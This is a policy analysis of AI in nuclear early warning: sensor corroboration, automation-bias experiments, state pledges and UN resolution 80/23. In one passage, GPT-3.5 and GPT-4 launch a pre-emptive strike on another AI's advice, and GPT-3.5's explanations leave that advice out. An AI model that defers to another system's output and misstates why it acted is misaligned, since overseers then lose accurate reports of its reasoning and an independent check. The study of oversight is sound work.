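Suppose that AI cuts the false attack warnings in the worked example by the same 80 percent, from one a year to one in five years. If the radar channel stays independent, a doubly confirmed false alarm comes once in 5,000 years, and a confirmed warning is real about 82 percent of the time. But suppose the same software also runs in the radar channel, and 5 percent of the remaining false warnings come from a fault that affects both channels. A doubly confirmed false alarm then comes about once in 100 years, ten times as often as with no AI. AI makes these alarms rarer only if shared faults cause fewer than about one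 in 250 of the remaining false warnings.

On these numbers, AI in one channel is a clear gain, but AI shared by both does more harm than good, even though it removes most false alarms. This supports requiring separate channels rather than banning AI from early warning altogether.

However, the 80 percent figure probably does not carry over directly to attack warnings. Nearly all false tracks are routine clutter that crews already reject, so the software mainly saves them work. The dangerous alarms have come from rare events, such as the glare of September 1983, and software trained on routine clutter might do no better with the next rare event.

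Sankaran suggests a use of AI that fits the corroboration rule better. He would train an algorithm on past false alerts and system failures to look for evidence that an alert is false. The known serious cases are few and have little in common, so they would provide limited training data. But a program that can only report evidence against an alert cannot turn a false warning into a launch. The corroboration rule need not exclude it, as long as nobody treats a failure to find such evidence as confirmation of the alert.

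### Do people check the machine?

The corroboration rule also relies on human judgment, which improves the check only if people can disagree with the machine. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who complained that US early warning reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems".

An undergraduate thesis tested this with a survey experiment that put 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. Each read five scenarios of a crisis between the United States and North Korea, with 25 early-warning indicators in each. They had one minute and 45 seconds per scenario to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned what North Korea had done. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless.

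One group worked without AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. One of these groups saw assessments that were about right in all four practice scenarios, while the other saw a plainly excessive alarm in one of them. In the final scenario, both groups saw an assessment that put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

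Of the people without AI, 8.8 percent launched. Of those whose AI had a perfect record, 31.4 percent did. Of those who had seen their AI fail once, 9.1 percent launched, which was not statistically different from the rate without AI.

The results are striking, but the sample was small. The percentages correspond to roughly 11 people in the group with the reliable AI and three or four in each of the others. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same bad advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may be deference to advice in general. The participants were also deciding whether to strike first based on a forecast, not judging whether missiles were already in the air.

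Even so, the finding fits a common worry about reliable systems. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Saltini imagines a false alarm in 2029 that leads to a nuclear counterattack because the AI has never been wrong before and nobody has time to verify the alarm. The experiment produced a mild version of this after only four good results, and a warning crew might see years of them.

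Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the launch rates apply to the worked example. If people let through 31 percent of the false alarms that the shared fault produces, one gets past them about every 60 years; at 9 percent, the interval is about 220 years. A sceptical crew is therefore valuable, but less so than removing the shared fault, which would lengthen the interval from 20 years to 1,000.

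The thesis's second experiment replaced the human participants with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and ran each ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the final scenario. With advice from the AI that had a perfect record, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited the indicators as the reason for the strike and did not mention the advice. Both models are long out of date, and ten runs is a very small sample. The result is still a reason not to count a second AI as a second check if it reads the first one's output.

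### Nine countries and a military academy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest study of automation bias in a military setting, used a much simpler task. Its participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, Russia and China, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with part of the picture hidden by clouds or other obstructions. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participants could change their answer.

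They changed it 23 percent of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. The pattern is plausible, but the measure counts every change of answer, including sensible ones, so 25 percent is not an error rate. People also deferred most often to a human analyst with extensive training, which adds to the suspicion that the nuclear experiment measured deference to advice in general as well as to machines.

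Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

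By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That rate would be a serious problem for detecting real attacks, but it probably overstates the distrust. The number of rounds analyzed matches the total expected if the analysis included people whose first answer was already right and so had nothing to change.

The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Relying on testing is sensible with aircraft, where testers can check the results, but it could mislead people in nuclear warning, because a system may pass every available test without ever having faced a real attack.

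### From survey participants to warning crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. The West Point results undercut that assumption. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice, so surveys of the public may well exaggerate how often trained crews would follow it. The cause of the difference is less clear, because the cadets had training in AI and in military decisions but also took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become familiar.

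Cadets also differ from warning crews. Each cadet judged pictures of aircraft alone, with only a little course credit at stake, whereas a crew at Buckley works as a team, follows procedures and has seen thousands of real tracks. These differences should make the crew better at spotting errors, but long experience of a reliable system may have the opposite effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An AI that rarely raises false alarms could therefore make a crew less likely to catch the ones it does raise.

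In combat, trained crews have both relied too much on automated systems and wrongly rejected them. In 2003, errors by the Patriot air-defence missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues report that in 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

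The aircraft experiments also could not measure how often people fail to act because a machine has stayed silent, since participants had no chance to revise their answers in rounds without advice. That error matters most for a missed attack, and a crew that relies on software to sort out false tracks would risk making it every day.

Training may at least help with false alarms. The thesis participants became sceptical again after seeing the AI fail once, which suggests that crews should regularly practise with an AI that makes mistakes. Commanders would have to keep these drills away from live displays, because a test scenario caused the 1979 alarm.

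None of these studies tested a president. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are too sure of themselves to follow a machine against their own judgment. This may be true of advice about whether to strike, but a false warning is presented to the president as a fact about incoming missiles. A leader who trusts only his own judgment would still base that judgment on the warning.

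## What nuclear-armed states do and have promised

Several nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons as their armed forces adopt AI. None of these pledges mentions a second sensor, whether or not it uses AI. They cover different steps between detection and launch, and some do not cover early warning.

### What the pledges cover

The corroboration rule should prevent an accident in which fusion software wrongly reports a missile attack, an officer reads the result to the emergency conference, the president believes it and orders a strike, and crews carry out the order. People make every decision in this scenario, but they all rely on one faulty output.

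France, the United Kingdom and the United States have come closest to promising that this will not happen. In a 2022 working paper they pledged "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapon employment". They repeated the pledge at the United Nations in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). The word "informing" covers early warning, since a warning is the main information a president would have. But the three governments could still claim to have kept the pledge in the imagined accident, because an officer handled the warning before the president heard it.

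The US-China statement of 16 November 2024 is much narrower. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a phrase that reappears in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Their statement rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but does not address how a president comes to believe that an attack is under way.

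According to Kimball, Congress made it national policy in a 2024 law that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The crews in the imagined accident would have met that requirement too.

The United States and Russia made further pledges in their reports to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Kimball, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The pledge omits the word "critical", which was in the 2022 version, so it exempts no step. But a person can be in the loop without controlling anything, so the new pledge may be weaker than the old one.

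Russia reported that human involvement and judgment are decisive "in the field of nuclear weapons". That field could include early warning, and "judgment" is close to what the corroboration rule requires of people. But the statement is so general that it is hard to think of a procedure that would clearly violate it.

| Pledge | What people must control or take part in | Does it reach early warning? |
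|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 and 2025 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Yes |
| US and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US law, 2024 | Execution of the president's decisions | No |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Possibly |

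Governments can also quietly drop such language. In 2023 the US State Department drafted a political declaration on military AI that invited other countries to adopt the formula about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the published version left it out. Kimball adds that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks about how each puts the "human in the loop" into practice.

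### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly first addressed the subject in resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025. The Assembly demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, but its resolutions do not bind states. The demand covers whole systems, not only the launch decision, so it presumably includes early warning.

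The preamble describes something quite like the imagined accident. It lists automation bias, "hallucinations" and misleading outputs among the dangers, and warns of "induced distortions in decision-making environments". But the remedy is again human control, with no mention of sensors or of confirming a warning.

The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to state that their systems will not start decisions on nuclear use autonomously. "Operationalizing" human control is the most demanding part of the text, because a government would have to explain how its control works. The Assembly softened the request by making reports to international forums voluntary and "without prejudice to national security". Mexico, which introduced the draft, assured other delegations that the draft would create no new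 process or mechanism, according to an automatic transcript of the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Mexico had weakened its draft to win their support. In the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate afterwards regretted the weaker text and complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

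### Why they would not support it

In their joint statement, France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave only one reason for opposing the text, which was that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They then restated their own pledge of human control. Their reason is a weak one for opposing a demand so close to what they had already promised. They may have objected more to the request to publish how human control works, but they did not say so.

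The US government had a broader objection to international rules on AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The US delegation feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. France and Britain did not oppose the companion resolution, so this broader objection explains the American vote better than theirs.

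Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate argued that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability, because it involves extremely sensitive systems. He also called the resolution premature because states have not agreed on definitions of AI or human control, and said that any commitment made without them would be open to varied interpretations. This objection has merit, though it also suits a government that wants no commitment. "Non-AI" alone has at least three readings, and a treaty containing the corroboration rule would have to choose one.

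India's delegate raised the same problem of definitions. He said that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons, a pledge about as broad as the US-China statement. But he thought AI might improve NC3, and did not want the Assembly to stigmatise a whole technology.

The reasons of the other two abstainers, Pakistan and China, are available only in summary. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, in a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, write that Pakistan found the resolution too narrow because AI also creates nuclear risks outside NC3. Pakistan also objected that the resolution ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and how much they disclose. They write that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, but those states disagreed about what was wrong with the text, so China's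 specific objections remain largely unclear. Israel and North Korea explained their votes on other drafts on 30 October but did not mention this one.

Some criticism came from governments without nuclear weapons. Switzerland voted in favour but said that the text neglected what is specific about human control in the nuclear field and left the follow-up vague. It also questioned a paragraph that seemed to confuse faults peculiar to AI with ordinary digital ones. Any corroboration rule triggered only by an "AI-flagged" warning would face this difficulty. It would not have applied to the US false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which came from a misplaced test scenario and a faulty chip.

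The resolution placed the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether a successor text followed. The NPT review conference that year ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. In June, governments and campaigners met in Geneva under the companion resolution. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Kimball called these exchanges inconclusive. On 4 December, WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons had asked all nuclear-armed states to keep these weapons under human control. The Assembly had demanded roughly the same thing a year earlier.

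### American practice

The US military has been adopting AI quickly. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in a written statement that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". In a passage that Kimball quotes, he said they help the command analyse and interpret "vast data streams". In October 2024 the commander at the time had said that advanced AI gave the United States a "decision advantage".

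Correll's wording does not establish that AI now judges missile warnings, because STRATCOM also plans operations and studies intelligence, and the data streams he mentions could belong to that work. That would fit the War on the Rocks account of the Pentagon's AI efforts and Shanahan's finding about NC3, although Shanahan's finding is now over a year old.

The Defense Innovation Unit's planned fusion engine is more directly relevant because the Pentagon wants it to identify missile threats. The United States would break its 2026 pledge if one of the engine's alerts reached a nuclear conference without a person handling it. Having an analyst simply forward the alert would satisfy the pledge but give the president little more protection against a false alarm.

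Northrop Grumman's filter for false satellite tracks is more consistent with the pledge because it leaves the decision to the operator. But a foreign government could not tell from these announcements whether the United States meant to keep any warning channel free of machine learning.

### China's early warning system

China has more recently acquired the means to launch on warning. The US Department of Defense reported in December 2025 that China uses several large radars and a set of infrared satellites to detect intercontinental missiles, so that it could strike back before the first one explodes. China therefore has the two kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology requires, but Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom, writing for Jamestown in April 2026, judge that it probably lacks that safeguard.

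Their first reason is that Chinese strategists value speed. A 2020 military textbook treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as prerequisites, and hardly mentions false alarms. A 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike their American counterparts, worried mainly about missing a real attack. More recently, China's National Defense University praised a research director in the missile force for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

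Richter and Tom also find that Chinese experts discuss false alarms mostly as an engineering problem. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Another group proposed combining several radar scans before declaring a detection. Each approach would improve one type of sensor without giving a commander a second type to consult.

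The research on sensor fusion is the most worrying part of their evidence. Engineers linked to the Korla missile test site have tried to speed up and automate missile recognition by combining data from many sensors, and other military researchers have used AI models to produce a single fused result. Several Chinese analysts hope that AI will separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Richter and Tom fear that under time pressure, operators would rely on a fused result reported with high confidence without checking whether two separate systems agreed. Fusion can also make it hard to trace a detection back to the sensor that made it, so operators might be unable to check even if they tried.

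However, in 2021 a writer in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have such a system. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would lead to more false alarms.

None of this shows what a Chinese warning crew would do. The Jamestown analysis is decent evidence of what Chinese experts care about, but much weaker evidence of how the system works. Richter and Tom say that secrecy prevents high confidence, and they accept that a military can fuse its data and still require two kinds of sensor to agree. Research papers are also a weak guide to operations, because engineers publish many ideas that armed forces never adopt, and several of the papers they cite date from 2017 to 2022. The same method would produce an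 alarming picture of the United States, where the Pentagon is seeking to buy fusion software and no public rule requires the president to wait for radar. Outsiders know about American dual phenomenology largely because STRATCOM had to release its instruction, and they have no comparable Chinese document.

If the two authors are right, the 2024 US-China statement addresses the less likely of two dangers. It commits Xi to human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which China probably has already, but does not cover the fused warning.

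Their article also shows a gap in the corroboration rule. Cruise missiles and bombers give off far less heat than a ballistic missile's plume, so infrared satellites struggle to detect them, and many can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Strictly requiring two kinds of sensor would in practice forbid a nuclear launch on a warning of such an attack. China might not find that hard to accept. Richter and Tom conclude that its military wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft in order to shoot them down, not to launch a nuclear counterstrike before they arrive.

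### Showing compliance without revealing secrets

A government that adopted the corroboration rule would have trouble proving that it had. Its rivals would want to know how its warning system works, and an attacker could use that knowledge to blind or deceive the system.

Without a state's cooperation, other governments could establish whether it owns two kinds of sensor, but not how it combines their reports. Large warning radars are difficult to hide, and the US Department of Defense described China's sensors without China's help.

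Resolution 80/23 requests published policies. To be useful, these would need more detail than any government has yet offered. They would explain what the government means by "non-AI", at what point the two channels first share software, who compares their reports, and what happens if confirmation does not arrive. These answers would not reveal a radar's range or a satellite's sensitivity. The STRATCOM instruction is an encouraging precedent because, even with its redactions, it shows how the command defines warning and grades its coverage.

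Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on their AI tools and on what they have done to reduce the risks. A single report might contain little of substance, but a series would let the experts notice when a commitment had been dropped, as one was from the 2023 declaration.

Richter and Tom would take dual phenomenology in China more seriously if fused data played only an advisory role, if separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor, or if leaders talked more about false alarms. These signs would be just as informative about other countries. A government could easily stage any one of them, for instance by publishing a few papers on separate algorithms, but years of consistent research, training and procurement would be harder to fake.

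Cleared national auditors, perhaps as part of a fail-safe review, could trace one early-warning channel from the antenna to the crew's display and publish only whether they found machine learning in it. Foreign governments would still have to trust the auditors.

A demonstration might persuade some skeptics. During an announced space launch, a radar crew could work with the fusion software switched off and tell foreign visitors when the rocket appeared and roughly where it was heading. The visitors could compare this report with the published flight plan. The demonstration would show that the radar channel works without the software, but it would show little about how the channel performs against a difficult target and nothing about what the crew switches on after the visitors leave.

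The president's promise to wait is the hardest part to verify, because inspectors cannot observe a decision before it is made. Rivals would have to judge the promise by whether the country could still retaliate after waiting. It would be fairly believable from a government with many submarines at sea, and much less so from one that expected to lose most of its missiles in the first half-hour.
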